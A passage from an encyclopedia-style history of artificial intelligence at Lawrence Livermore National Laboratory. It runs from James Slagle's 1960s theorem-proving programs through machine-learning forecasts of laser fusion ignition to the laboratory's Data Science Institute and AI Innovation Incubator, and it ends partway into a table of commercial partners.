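# The History of Artificial Intelligence at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory

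## The weapons laboratory and its first AI group

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) is a United States nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, about 40 miles southeast of Berkeley. Its staff design nuclear warheads, keep existing ones reliable, and do research on lasers, energy, biology and computing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, oversees the laboratory. The University of California ran it under contract until 2007, when a consortium company, Lawrence Livermore National Security, took over.

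People at Livermore have worked on artificial intelligence since the early 1960s, though the public record has a long gap. They began with rule-based reasoning programs. Decades later they combined neural networks with physics simulation, then organised data science across the laboratory, and most recently began using general-purpose models from outside companies. Much of this history follows from the laboratory's main job and the computers it bought for it.

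### Weapons design and the demand for speed

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949. The physicist Edward Teller, who had pressed for a hydrogen bomb since the war, lobbied for a second weapons laboratory to compete with Los Alamos. Ernest Lawrence, who headed the University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, offered a former naval air station at Livermore as the site. The new branch opened on September 2, 1952, with a staff of 123 and a projected first-year budget of $600,000, according to *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998), published in the laboratory's own magazine, *Science & Technology Review*. By 1958 it had 3,000 employees and a budget of $55 million. It was still part of the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory through the 1960s, and its first AI researchers published under that name.

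Weapons designers needed to know what happens inside a device in the instant it explodes, but they could carry out only a limited number of test explosions, so they simulated explosions on computers. A physics simulation calculates how an object changes over time from the physical laws that govern it. The programmer divides the object into a grid of small cells and gives each cell a starting density, temperature, pressure and velocity. The computer calculates how much mass, momentum and energy will cross from each cell into its neighbours during a very short interval, updates all the values, and repeats the process for many thousands of intervals. Smaller cells give more detail but require much more computation. Halving their width in three dimensions makes eight times as many cells, and the interval usually has to be halved too, so the work increases about sixteenfold, and a laboratory that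 depends on such calculations can use the full capacity of any computer it buys.

Livermore bought a great many computers. George Michael lists the large machines that arrived between 1953 and 1978 in *An Oral and Pictorial History of Large Scale Scientific Computing*. Michael joined the laboratory in 1953, retired in 1991, and collected the recollections of its early programmers without official sponsorship. The first machine, a UNIVAC 1, arrived in 1953 and had a memory of 1,000 words of twelve decimal digits each. In April 1964, the laboratory received the first of four CDC 6600s, then the fastest computer in existence, with 128,000 words of memory. According to Michael, the designers kept demanding faster computers, and the laboratory picked whichever machine its maker claimed was fastest.

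The United States observed a moratorium on nuclear tests from November 1958 to September 1961, while Livermore was finishing the warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile. The designers had changed the warhead since its last field test, and they trusted the changes largely because they had modelled them on computers. The Navy accepted the first 16 warheads in July 1960, during the moratorium. In May 1962, a submarine fired a Polaris missile whose warhead exploded as intended over the open ocean, which supported the designers' trust in their calculations.

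The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Livermore's main weapons task changed from designing new warheads to stockpile stewardship, which means keeping existing warheads reliable through simulation, experiment and inspection. Simulation had previously helped designers choose which devices to explode, but now it had to replace much of the testing. Science & Technology Review reported in 1998 that the laboratory was investing heavily in computing so that it could analyse the ageing stockpile virtually and check the results against data from past tests.

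Unlike simulation, learning from data does not require any laws of physics. The programmer supplies examples, each an input paired with the right output, and a formula with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure changes the numbers until the formula's outputs come close to those in the examples. The finished formula can be very quick to run, but there is little reason to trust it on inputs far from the examples. Livermore researchers would eventually combine the two methods in surrogate models, fast statistical models that they trained on the results of slow simulations. The laboratory's first AI group worked instead on programs that search for proofs.

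### James Slagle and SAINT

The group belonged to the Mathematics and Computing Division under Sidney Fernbach. In 1952, Teller had lured Fernbach back to Livermore from a postdoctoral year at Stanford. Fernbach handled the purchase of the UNIVAC and every computer after it. Michael also credits him with much of the effort that persuaded the US Department of Labor to recognise programming as a profession.

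The laboratory recruited James Slagle to lead its AI work. Slagle, a mathematician from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had been blind since childhood and had studied under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The birth of Artificial Intelligence (AI) research*, the main published account of the group, places its start around the mid-1960s. The group probably started a little earlier, since Chess Programming Wiki's *James R. Slagle* lists a 1963 paper on game trees as number 3 in a series of Artificial Intelligence Group reports.

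Slagle's reputation rested on SAINT (Symbolic Automatic Integrator), a program he wrote at MIT for his 1961 dissertation. SAINT solved integration problems symbolically, as a student does on paper. Differentiation follows fixed rules, but a first-year student integrating an expression must often guess at a method, such as a substitution or a rearrangement that splits the expression into a sum. Each guess replaces the problem with new ones. The student must solve every part of a sum, but needs only one that works among several plausible substitutions. Slagle gave SAINT many of the methods and rules of thumb that students use, and the program searched through the resulting possibilities.

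According to the laboratory, SAINT solved 84 of 86 test problems, 54 of which came from MIT's final examinations in freshman calculus. Slagle reported in *A Heuristic Program that Solves Symbolic Integration Problems in Freshman Calculus* (1963) that it solved 52 of the 54 MIT problems, at an average of two minutes each on an IBM 7090. If both counts refer to the same trial, the two problems SAINT missed were both from the MIT examinations. Livermore, where weapons designers also used the 7090, had received the first of its four in April 1960.

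Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes SAINT as one of the first expert systems, programs that imitate the decisions of a human specialist. The term came into use later and fits SAINT only loosely, because the program had the expertise of a good college freshman and was interesting for how it searched.

### How MULTIPLE chose what to try next

SAINT could only do calculus. At Livermore, Slagle wanted a search method that did not depend on the subject, and the result was MULTIPLE, the "MULTIpurpose theorem-proving heuristic Program that LEarns". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens a search but does not guarantee success. Without one, a program looking for a perfect first move in checkers would have to search about 10⁴⁰ possible games.

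MULTIPLE represented a problem as a tree of propositions. The proposition at the top was the one the program was trying to prove or disprove. Below each proposition were others that bore on it, and the branches ended in propositions the program had not yet examined. Each proposition had an estimated probability of being true. The program then had to decide which unexamined proposition to work on.

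Slagle's answer was a quantity called merit. Slagle and Halpern (1982), in *An Intelligent Control Strategy for Computer Consultation*, define the merit of an unexamined proposition as the size of the change in the top proposition's probability per unit of cost spent on the unexamined one. For a proposition two levels down, the chain rule of calculus splits this into three factors:

merit = |∂P(top)/∂P(middle)| × |∂P(middle)/∂P(bottom)| × |∂P(bottom)/∂cost|

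The last factor estimates how much a unit of work on the bottom proposition would change its probability. The other two measure how strongly that change would carry upward, and they follow from the logic of the tree. If a proposition requires all the propositions below it, and those are independent, its probability is the product of theirs, and the influence of each is the product of the others' probabilities. If any one of them is enough, the proposition's probability is one minus the product of their probabilities of being false, and the influence of each is the probability that all the others are false.

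In an example with invented numbers, a theorem has two possible proofs. Route A needs both lemma 1 and lemma 2, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. Route B needs only lemma 3, with probability 0.2. Route A therefore has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the theorem has a probability of 1 − (0.55 × 0.8) = 0.56. The example assumes that a unit of work shifts the probability of any lemma by 0.3, so the lemmas differ in how much that work matters only because of the logical structure of the proofs.

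| Lemma | Probability | Influence on the theorem | Shift per unit of cost | Merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (route A) | 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.120 |
| 2 (route A) | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.3 | 0.216 |
| 3 (route B) | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.165 |

MULTIPLE works on lemma 2, the less certain of the two lemmas on the more promising route, route A. Suppose it finds that lemma 2 requires two further results, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. The probability of lemma 2 drops to 0.1 and that of route A to 0.09. The theorem now depends mostly on route B, so the influence of lemma 3 rises from 0.55 to 0.91 and its merit to 0.273. The best remaining candidate on route A is the less likely of the two new results, with a merit of 0.108, so MULTIPLE sets route A aside and turns to lemma 3. A depth-first search, which finishes one branch before it starts another, would have continued with lemma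 2.

After each expansion, the program passed the best merit up the tree one level at a time, comparing it at each level with the best from the neighbouring branches, as in a knockout tournament. This bookkeeping took little time, because the time required grew with the depth of the tree rather than its total size.

In 1968 Slagle and Philip Bursky published tests of MULTIPLE using kalah, a board game for two players. They first had the program prove or disprove propositions about the ends of games, then, after some changes, had it play. They compared it with alpha-beta search, the standard method for games, which looks ahead through the possible moves but skips those that cannot affect the choice. In their abstract, which the Chess Programming Wiki reprints, they call the results encouraging and the program fast and efficient, and judge it most useful on large problems. The laboratory's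 account describes the design as flexible enough for geometry, calculus and checkers, but Slagle and Halpern name only two domains in which anyone had used it, kalah and a form of logical theorem proving called resolution.

The method's weak point was its starting estimates. The rules for combining probabilities are exact if the propositions are independent, but they don't determine how likely an unexamined proposition is or how much a unit of work would change that likelihood. The learning in the program's name was meant to improve these estimates. By 1971, a version of MULTIPLE for theorem proving scored logical clauses on thirteen general features, and a regression program set each feature's weight from the record of earlier searches. The fitted weights greatly improved the solutions to problems like those that had supplied the data, and also helped with some other kinds.

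### The end of the group

According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, government money for exploratory AI research had nearly disappeared by the mid-1970s, the laboratory dissolved the group, and Slagle left. The laboratory's account gives no exact date and cites no document from the time.

Slagle probably left Livermore in the late 1960s, some years before the funding collapse that the laboratory gives as the background to the group's closure. Ever Loved's *James's obituary* lists the places where he led computer science laboratories, with the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between Livermore and the Naval Research Laboratory. Richard Lee, who wrote several papers with Slagle from 1969 onward, was already working at NIH in 1968. The 1971 learning experiments may therefore not have been Livermore work. If the group lost its founder before its funding, the shortage of money only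 partly explains the closure.

Conditions inside the laboratory probably mattered as well. Michael's introduction to the oral history does not discuss the AI group, but his description of computing at Livermore helps explain why the group existed and why it ended. The laboratory had plenty of money, and its managers did not interfere as long as the weapons work got done, so a few people could write programs that played kalah. But the weapons divisions controlled at least 85% of the computing budget, and managers tolerated computer research only as far as it served weapons design. Senior scientists, but not programmers, could spend six hours a week on their own research. As the laboratory aged, the weapons divisions increasingly preferred to buy what they needed from outside, and managers became less tolerant of computer research. Michael may have been biased, since he was a programmer who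 felt that managers had undervalued his colleagues. Still, a group whose programs proved theorems and played games had little to offer a weapons designer, and it is hard to see who at Livermore would have defended it when money ran short.

Slagle later applied his ideas outside Livermore. In 1982, at the Naval Research Laboratory, he and Halpern adapted merit to expert systems such as MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, so that the system would ask its user the most useful question first and stop when no answer could change the conclusion much.

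No comparable link connects the group to Livermore's own later work. The laboratory's account goes from the closure to a general remark about the field's ups and downs, then to the data science of the 2010s, without naming a person, program or method that carried over. Both the early group and the later researchers used regression, but statisticians had used it long before either. The weapons programme did leave the later researchers very large computers, the staff who ran them, and simulations that produced more data than anyone could read. On the public evidence, machine learning at Livermore had a separate origin in computing and simulation.

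Little is public about AI at Livermore between the mid-1970s and 2013, when the laboratory began a Data Science Initiative. The 1998 history in the laboratory's magazine covers lasers, fusion, genetics and supercomputers but does not mention AI, not even Slagle's group. But Michael recalls that the laboratory's programmers published hardly any of their original work, partly for security and partly because they gained nothing by publishing, so smaller AI projects could have existed in those decades without leaving much public record.

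## Joining neural networks to physics simulation

According to LLNL, Jim Brase, a manager in its computing directorate, began coupling machine learning with simulations around 2012, first for cybersecurity. A few years later, Brase and the physicist Brian Spears applied the idea to laser fusion. In this approach, which they called cognitive simulation (CogSim), researchers train machine-learning models on simulations and then correct the models with experimental data. Livermore has since applied it to antibodies and drug molecules, but its researchers have published the most detail about fusion.

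### Few shots and imperfect simulations

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a laser at Livermore that compresses small fuel capsules to produce nuclear fusion. Its 192 beams enter a hohlraum, a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser, and heat the inside walls until they give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a capsule about two millimetres wide, and the recoil drives the rest of the shell inward, squeezing the fuel until its nuclei fuse. The fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The goal was ignition, a shot that releases more energy than the laser delivers to the target. This definition excludes the energy needed to run the laser, about 300 megajoules (MJ) from the power grid to deliver about 2.

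NIF fires only about ten full-scale shots with deuterium-tritium fuel a year, so designers explore most of their options with HYDRA, Livermore's simulation code for fusion targets. A detailed three-dimensional simulation of everything from the laser beams to the burning fuel takes too much computing time to run often. Designers therefore simulate in one or two dimensions with simplified physics, and the results can be badly wrong for the most demanding implosions. They can adjust a simulation by hand until it matches a particular shot, but the adjustment is reliable only for similar designs.

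### How cognitive simulation works

The researchers choose a range for each input, such as the thickness of the shell or the power of the laser, and run thousands of simulations at combinations spread across those ranges. They then train a surrogate model on the results, usually a neural network, which passes its input numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, and the results become the input to the next layer. The surrogate can evaluate millions of designs in minutes, but it also reproduces the simulations' errors.

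Transfer learning is meant to correct those errors. The researchers freeze the early layers of the network and retrain only the last few on data from real shots. The technique comes from image recognition, where early layers detect edges and simple shapes found in any picture, and later layers detect the details of a particular kind of object. The researchers hope that in fusion the early layers hold general relationships that the simulations get roughly right. They can then use the corrected model to find a promising design, test it in a real shot, add the result to the data and retrain.

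An example with invented numbers shows how a few shots can change a prediction learned from thousands of simulations. Suppose 10,000 simulations cover shells between 70 and 90 micrometres thick. The network's early layers reduce each design to two scores, how well the fuel compresses (C) and how stable the implosion is (S). The last layer predicts the energy released, in arbitrary units, as 0.6C + 0.2S. The team fires two real shots, with shells of 70 and 75 micrometres, and measures 1.0 and 1.7, where the network predicted 6.0 and 6.2. Retraining keeps the scores fixed and adjusts only the two weights, giving 0.1C + 0.2S, which fits both shots.

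| Shell thickness (micrometres) | C | S | Prediction from simulations | Prediction after two shots | Straight line through the two shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 75 | 9 | 4 | 6.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 80 | 7 | 7 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 85 | 4 | 9 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

The best design moves from 75 to 85 micrometres, although nobody has fired a shell thicker than 75. The straight line in the last column is fitted to the shots alone, and it keeps rising because two points can't show that very thick shells perform worse. The team might try 80 next, to stay closer to its data. If that shot gives 1.9 instead of the predicted 2.1, the best-fitting weights become about 0.10 and 0.17, and the prediction for 85 drops from 2.2 to 2.0. All of this relies on the two scores, so if the simulations are wrong about how stability changes with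 thickness, new weights in the last layer can't correct the error.

### From simulated implosions to real shots

*Zonal Flow Generation in Inertial Confinement Fusion Implosions* (Peterson, Humbird and colleagues, 2016), published in a physics journal in 2017, describes an early large study that used only simulations. The team looked for a capsule design that would ignite even when the X-rays pushed on it unevenly. They ran about 60,000 two-dimensional HYDRA simulations on Trinity, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, varying nine inputs that described the strength and symmetry of the X-rays and the density of the gas inside the capsule. The simulations took about 39 million processor-hours and produced an estimated five petabytes of raw data, which the team's software had to analyse and erase during the runs.

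The surrogate in this study was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, rather than a neural network. Peterson and colleagues trained it on 80% of the simulations. On the other 20%, its mean error for the logarithm of the energy yield was 8%. To test whether a design was robust, they made 1,000 small random changes to its inputs and counted how often the surrogate still predicted a yield above 1 MJ. They then searched for designs that were robust and also performed well, and found an egg-shaped implosion, although designers normally try to keep the fuel round.

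According to the surrogate, a 2% lopsidedness in the X-rays would stop the round design from igniting at any drive strength in the study, while the egg would ignite at the same strength as before. New HYDRA simulations of the egg, which was outside the surrogate's training data, gave 16.6 MJ, close to the surrogate's prediction of 15.2 MJ. They also showed rings of swirling gas that steadied the implosion. The study included no laser shots, so it did not test whether a real capsule would behave the same way. *Exploring robust, high yield ICF designs using Bayesian optimization* describes a later search, also by simulation, that started from the egg.

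In *Transfer learning to model inertial confinement fusion experiments*, Humbird, Peterson and McClarren (2018) trained neural networks on real shots as well as simulations. The 23 shots came from Omega, a laser at the University of Rochester whose beams strike the capsule directly, without a hohlraum. They trained five small networks on 30,000 one-dimensional simulations with nine inputs, then retrained the last two layers of each on 20 of the shots and tested it on the other three. In one of the networks, those layers contained about 800 adjustable numbers, but the 20 shots, with five measurements each, supplied only 100 values. Many different settings would have fitted the data, so the result depended heavily on what the network had already learned from simulations.

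In the test that most resembled a forecast, Humbird and colleagues retrained the networks on the oldest 19 shots and used them to predict the newest four. The predictions were accurate, though the new shots differed only slightly from the old ones. An intermediate round of retraining on more detailed simulations made no significant difference, although the team had expected it to help. This was because the detailed simulations, which took ten hours each instead of ten minutes, matched the experiments no better than the faster ones.

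Designs chosen with the corrected networks had a thicker layer of frozen fuel than designs chosen with the simulations. Researchers at Rochester had used simpler statistical formulas to conclude that the layer should be thicker, and had confirmed it in a series of shots. The experimental support for designing Omega shots from data therefore came from Rochester's method rather than Livermore's networks.

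NIF was harder to model. Its shots belonged to many different campaigns, and it was difficult to find more than a dozen with similar enough settings to train one model. Humbird, Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion*, got around this by training a network to turn simulated results into measured ones, so that it no longer needed the settings at all. They used an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its inputs through a narrow middle layer and then tries to reconstruct them. Theirs took seven simulated quantities, compressed them to five numbers and expanded them again. It learned how the quantities vary together from 160,000 HYDRA simulations. The team then retrained the last two layers to produce the values measured in real shots. They had 47 shots and set aside the seven most recent as a test. The errors on those seven, before and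 after retraining on 20 earlier shots, were:

| Quantity | Error of the simulation | Error after transfer learning |
|---|---|---|
| Time of peak fusion | 9% | 4% |
| Duration of fusion | 50% | 14% |
| Neutrons from deuterium-tritium fusion (logarithm) | 73% | 3% |
| Ion temperature from deuterium-tritium fusion | 200% | 7% |
| Neutrons from deuterium-deuterium fusion (logarithm) | 87% | 7% |
| Ion temperature from deuterium-deuterium fusion | 300% | 7% |
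| Share of neutrons slowed by dense fuel | 14% | 8% |

These improvements would look smaller against a designer's best simulation. To save computing time, the team used one-dimensional hohlraum simulations without the usual adjustments, so the starting errors were high. Most campaigns were aiming for the same conditions, so the shots had fairly similar results. Predicting the average of earlier shots might have done quite well too, but the paper compares the network only with the uncorrected simulations. It proposes the full loop, in which the corrected model helps choose the next shot, but demonstrates only the prediction.

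### Software and hardware for larger networks

The networks in these two studies were tiny, but other Livermore researchers were training much larger ones. They wrote LBANN (the Livermore Big Artificial Neural Network toolkit) to spread the training of a network over many processors. Spears reported in *Cognitive Simulation* (2020), the slides for a university talk, that the team had increased its training set from 10,000 simulations in October 2018 to 100 million in August 2019. It had also trained a network on all of Sierra, Livermore's flagship supercomputer, using about 17,000 graphics processors. These networks predicted X-ray images as well as single numbers. A second network estimated the inputs from the predicted outputs, and training penalised the pair when those estimates differed from the original inputs. LLNL's *Deep learning-based surrogate models outperform simulators and could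 hasten scientific discoveries* describes a published model of this type.

In 2020 the laboratory also connected specialised AI hardware to two smaller machines, adding a Cerebras CS-1, built around a single very large chip, to the Lassen supercomputer and a SambaNova system to the Corona cluster. One purpose was to speed up the simulations themselves. HYDRA's calculation of how hot atoms absorb and emit radiation is slow, and a neural network can replace it. Spears reported a 6.5-fold speed-up in a test simulation of a hohlraum, and wrote that the CS-1 returned this kind of data much faster than Sierra's processors. It is unclear how much the new hardware contributed to the fusion forecasts. The laboratory's list of machines used for that work includes Lassen and Corona but not the Cerebras or SambaNova systems.

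### The forecast of December 2022

In August 2021, a NIF shot released a record 1.35 MJ from about 1.9 MJ of laser energy, just short of ignition. The laboratory then repeated the shot several times, but the results varied widely because capsules have different flaws and the laser never fires exactly the same way twice. The repeats gave the CogSim team a chance to measure how much the results of a single design could vary.

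*Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) explains how the team turned these shots into a forecast. They began with about 30,000 simulations of the 2021 capsule, varying eight inputs that mostly represented faults such as lopsided X-rays, mistimed shocks or shell material mixing into the fuel, and trained a neural network on the results. Nobody can measure most of these faults directly, so the team inferred them with Bayesian statistics. A computer tried about a million combinations and favoured those for which the network's predictions matched the real measurements. Doing this jointly for the 2021 shot and three repeats gave a distribution of the faults to expect at NIF.

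The next design used 2.05 MJ of laser energy and a thicker capsule. The team could have as little as two weeks to make a prediction, which was not enough time for another 30,000 simulations, so they ran a few dozen at carefully chosen points and retrained the network on those. They then fed the distribution of faults into the retrained network, which gave a range of possible energy yields. The share of that range above 2.05 MJ was the probability of ignition.

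This method differed from the transfer learning in the earlier papers. It retrained the network to adapt it from simulations of one design to simulations of another, and used the real shots in the Bayesian step. The estimate of how much shots vary came from only four experiments.

The team finished its analysis in late November and showed the results to the laboratory's leaders a few days before NIF's December 5, 2022 shot. LLNL reports a predicted 50.2% probability of ignition, compared with 17.3% for the 2021 design. Kustowski and colleagues report 48% and 7%. Imperial College London, in a notice for a talk about the work, reports that the forecast was around 50% a week before the shot. The shot released 3.15 MJ, about one and a half times the energy the laser delivered.

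The team's paper on the forecast appeared in *Science* in August 2025. LLNL (2025) announced the forecast as a successful prediction made days before the shot. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives the paper's probability of ignition as 74%. In the same article, Humbird attributes a rise from 50% to 70% to later changes in the model's physics. The team most likely forecast about 50% before the shot and calculated 74% after the result was known, using a revised model whose physics may have been better.

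### Predicting the shot and designing it

Livermore has often credited AI with a part in achieving ignition. *Cognitive Simulation Supercharges Scientific Research* (Science & Technology Review, 2022) reports that researchers were already using CogSim tools to design ignition experiments. LLNL's *Data science meets fusion* credits the team with setting parameters for simulations that led up to the successful shot.

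Accounts from the shot's designers suggest a smaller role for machine learning. Annie Kritcher, who led the design work, found through HYDRA simulations that a thicker capsule would make better use of the extra laser energy and keep the fuel cleaner. Her team also adjusted how energy moved between the beams to make the implosion more symmetrical. The designers then passed their specifications to the CogSim team. *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*, FedScoop's report on the press conference announcing the result, states that the designers relied on traditional methods and used machine learning only for predictions. This is consistent with the timing of the forecast, which was ready only days before the shot.

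Machine learning may still have helped in less direct ways. The CogSim team had analysed earlier NIF shots and estimated how much each fault had reduced the yield. This could have informed the designers' choices, though no published account links a particular design change to it. NIF staff had also trained a network to classify damage on the laser's optics with over 98% accuracy, a task an expert had previously done by inspecting images one at a time. That helps keep the laser running but has little to do with predicting fusion. On the public evidence, AI forecast the first ignition shot, but physicists designed it with conventional simulations.

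### What one forecast can prove

A 50% forecast is hard to prove wrong with a single shot, because it would have looked equally reasonable if the capsule had failed. The full range of predicted yields is more informative. A 50% chance of exceeding 2.05 MJ means the median prediction was about 2.05 MJ, well below the actual yield of 3.15 MJ. Spears recalled that the actual yield still fell within the central half of the predicted range, near the upper end.

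The comparison between designs is stronger evidence. By the team's own figures, the probability of ignition would have been only 7% to 17% if the new design had been no better than the old one, so the result supports the model's prediction that the design had improved. But Kritcher's HYDRA simulations had already indicated an improvement, and one success can't show whether the machine learning added anything to the designers' judgement. Humbird made a similar point after the shot, saying that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model."

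The team went on to forecast later shots. Kustowski and colleagues reported in November 2023 that further shots with 2.05 MJ of laser energy had validated the predictions. In their abstract for the same talk, they more cautiously described these shots as only beginning to form a validation set. The team had also adapted the method between shots, so the later results do not all test the same model. A proper test would check whether about half of the shots given a 50% chance of ignition ignite, which would take a long time at about ten full-scale shots a year.

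The same talk included forecasts for three designs that NIF had not yet fired, with probabilities of ignition between 74% and 93%. The team suggested choosing designs partly by how little their results were likely to vary, so that the model would be used in design as well as forecasting. Project IceCap has since adopted that idea. The University of Notre Dame's *Harnessing exascale and machine learning to advance fusion energy science*, a notice for a talk by Humbird, describes a system that automatically searches for robust, high-yield NIF designs. It combines capsule and hohlraum simulations with a model of how past shots varied, so the search can reject a design that performs well only when nothing goes wrong.

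## Building a laboratory-wide AI organisation

The team that forecast the ignition shot was one of many at Livermore that began using machine learning in the 2010s. Managers tried to connect these teams through a Data Science Initiative in 2013, the Data Science Institute (DSI) in 2018 and the AI Innovation Incubator (AI3) in 2021. The DSI recruits, trains and advises people, while AI3 sets up joint projects with companies and universities. The laboratory's senior managers and review committees continued to make decisions about internal research money.

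### Scattered projects and the 2013 initiative

At the start of 2013, data science at Livermore was a collection of tools that computer scientists had built for particular projects. *Dealing with Data Overload in the Scientific Realm* (Science & Technology Review, 2013) describes three of them. One group wrote software to predict which mutated dengue viruses would survive. Collaborators in Texas engineered 32 of the mutants and found that the software was right about 26. Another group developed methods for spotting cyberattacks and other anomalies in data that arrived too fast to store. A third led an international network that gave climate researchers access to more than 1.8 petabytes of simulation results. The groups also had different sponsors. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for the virus work, and the laboratory's internal research fund paid for the work on fast data.

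LLNL launched the Data Science Initiative that year to apply its supercomputers and data analysis to national security work. *Celebrating the DSI's first five years* (Auten, 2023), the laboratory's own history of the period, explains that LLNL's experimental facilities were producing large amounts of data every day. Little is public about the Initiative's budget or staff. Route Fifty's *Lawrence Livermore explores the shape of data, expanding query-free analytics* (2014) gives one example of how a new method reached Livermore at the time. In February 2013, the laboratory agreed to try outside software that finds patterns in mixed data without a query from the user. Personal connections between laboratory staff and people at DARPA led to the agreement. Almost a year later, Livermore researchers were still looking at ways to use the software.

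According to the laboratory, data science became more common in its programmes under the Initiative, but Livermore still needed more people with the right training and had to keep up with a quickly changing field. It was also competing for trained staff with technology companies in nearby Silicon Valley.

### An institute that does not fund research

In 2017, three managers proposed the Data Science Institute (DSI). Jim Brase, who had helped start the cognitive simulation work, was deputy associate director for computing programmes. Rob Sharpe held the equivalent post for engineering research, and Eric McKinzie for Global Security, the directorate that deals with proliferation, terrorism and similar threats. The director they chose, Michael Goldman, led a computing group and helped manage a Global Security programme. The DSI opened in early 2018.

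A council of researchers from across the laboratory helped Goldman run the DSI. Auten (2018), in *New Data Science Institute supports explosive growth of data science*, lists the first members as Barry Chen, Ana Kupresanin, Peer-Timo Bremer, Dan Faissol and Michael Schneider. They worked in fields as different as large-scale machine learning, which Bremer studied, and dark matter, which Schneider studied using telescope surveys. At the DSI's first workshop, held in August 2018 at a winery in Livermore, Goldman told more than 200 people that "one of our goals is to break down as many stovepipes as possible." According to LLNL's *Data science workshop embraces multidisciplinary community*, some of them said they hadn't known the laboratory worked on the problems they were hearing about.

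The Computing, Engineering and Global Security directorates paid for the DSI. The weapons directorate and NIF did not, although both already used data science and NNSA's weapons programmes supply most of Livermore's money (about $2.4 billion of $3.7 billion in fiscal year 2025). Weapons researchers still took part from the start. Brian Spears spoke at the first workshop, and Kupresanin later took a senior post in weapons simulation while serving on the council. But the DSI had no ambassador to the weapons programme until 2024, when it created the role and appointed Josh Ottaway, who led a group that monitors the ageing stockpile.

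The DSI does not directly fund research projects. Much of the laboratory's exploratory work depends on the Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) programme, which spends about 6% of the budget on competing proposals from staff. The committees of Livermore experts that review these proposals had not included data scientists, even as more proposals came to rely on data science. The DSI's council successfully pushed to add them. A physicist can judge whether a question about fusion is worth asking, but may not notice that a team plans to test its network on its training data. Adding data scientists was probably the DSI's most direct influence on which research went ahead, though Auten gives no figures on whether the committees' decisions changed.

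The DSI also runs a consulting service, in which statisticians and machine-learning researchers advise other teams for short periods. Teams often ask how many experiments they need. In a hypothetical example, a team wants to know whether a new printing method makes stronger parts. The strength of individual parts has a standard deviation of 10 units, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. It must test about 16 parts of each kind to detect an improvement of 10 units, and about 63 of each to detect an improvement of 5 units. If it tests only 16 of each, it will miss the smaller improvement about 70% of the time and may abandon a method that works. Such advice takes little work to give, but it is of little use once the experiments are done. Some consultations have grown into longer collaborations, including LDRD projects.

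Since 2019, the DSI has published datasets on fusion, astrophysics, medical diagnosis, 3D printing and other subjects through its Open Data Initiative. The library of the University of California (UC), San Diego, hosts several of them. Much of Livermore's data is secret, so these datasets give students and outside researchers a rare chance to work on problems like the laboratory's own.

### Interns and retrained staff

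The DSI's other main job was recruitment. It took over an internship called Data Heroes and renamed it the Data Science Summer Institute. Students spend 12 weeks on a laboratory project, such as finding asteroids in telescope images. According to Auten, thousands applied each year for about 30 places. By May 2023, more than 150 students had completed the programme and the laboratory had offered nearly 30 of them full-time staff jobs.

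That is a little under one in five. The rate may understate the programme's value, because recent interns were still studying and could receive offers later. But the figure counts offers rather than acceptances, and some of these students might have applied to Livermore anyway. If data science was among the laboratory's fastest-growing fields, as its managers said, thirty offers in five years would have met only a small part of the laboratory's needs.

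A shorter programme, the Data Science Challenge, began in 2019 with students from UC Merced and later added UC Riverside. Teams spend two weeks on a single scientific problem. More than a quarter of participants went on to apply for Livermore internships. According to UC Merced, the 2026 challenge, on AI for 3D printing, had room for about 40 students, half of them from Merced. The summer institute was still recruiting for 2026, with a choice of two 12-week sessions.

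The DSI also retrains existing staff. Its Immersion Program gives employees from non-technical jobs up to a year of training with mentors while they work towards a degree. Only two people had completed it by 2023. One of them, Cindy Gonzales, joined the laboratory in an administrative job in 2016 and later became the DSI's deputy director.

Brian Giera, a materials and manufacturing researcher, succeeded Goldman as director in April 2023. *Welcome new DSI team members* (Auten, 2024) describes how Giera and Gonzales expanded the organisation. They put the two student programmes under one leadership team, added three deputy directors to the consulting service and started courses in AI for laboratory staff. They have also begun advising people outside the laboratory, and in 2026 they presented California lawmakers with an eight-page guide to AI, as the Livermore Lab Foundation reports. The foundation,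 a charity that supports Livermore's research, paid for the guide.

Giera's own research shows how the DSI's leaders depend on other sources of money. LDRD paid for Giera's project to inspect 3D-printed parts virtually, using sensor data from the printing process. LLNL's *2026 Investment Strategy for Science and Technology* (2026) reports that the method can cut inspection time by a factor of 120,000. The laboratory demonstrated it on a single printing technique.

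### AI3 and its first partners

The DSI already had some contact with industry. In a 2020 poster, LLNL called it a "communication switchboard" between the laboratory, universities, companies and other national laboratories. By then, Livermore was also using AI hardware from Cerebras and SambaNova. In December 2021 it launched AI3 to organise work that involved building things with companies, not just talking to them. In the launch material, reprinted in AIwire's *LLNL Launches AI Innovation Incubator (AI3)* (2021), the laboratory acknowledged that "most work advancing AI is outside the Lab."

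AI3's job was to promote a common view of how to use AI in applied science, run joint projects with outside partners, and move successful projects into the laboratory's programmes. Livermore could offer its partners difficult scientific problems, data from its experiments and some of the world's fastest computers, in exchange for companies' chips, software and expertise that the laboratory lacked.

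The laboratory named seven initial commercial partners:

| Partner | Business | Position at the launch |
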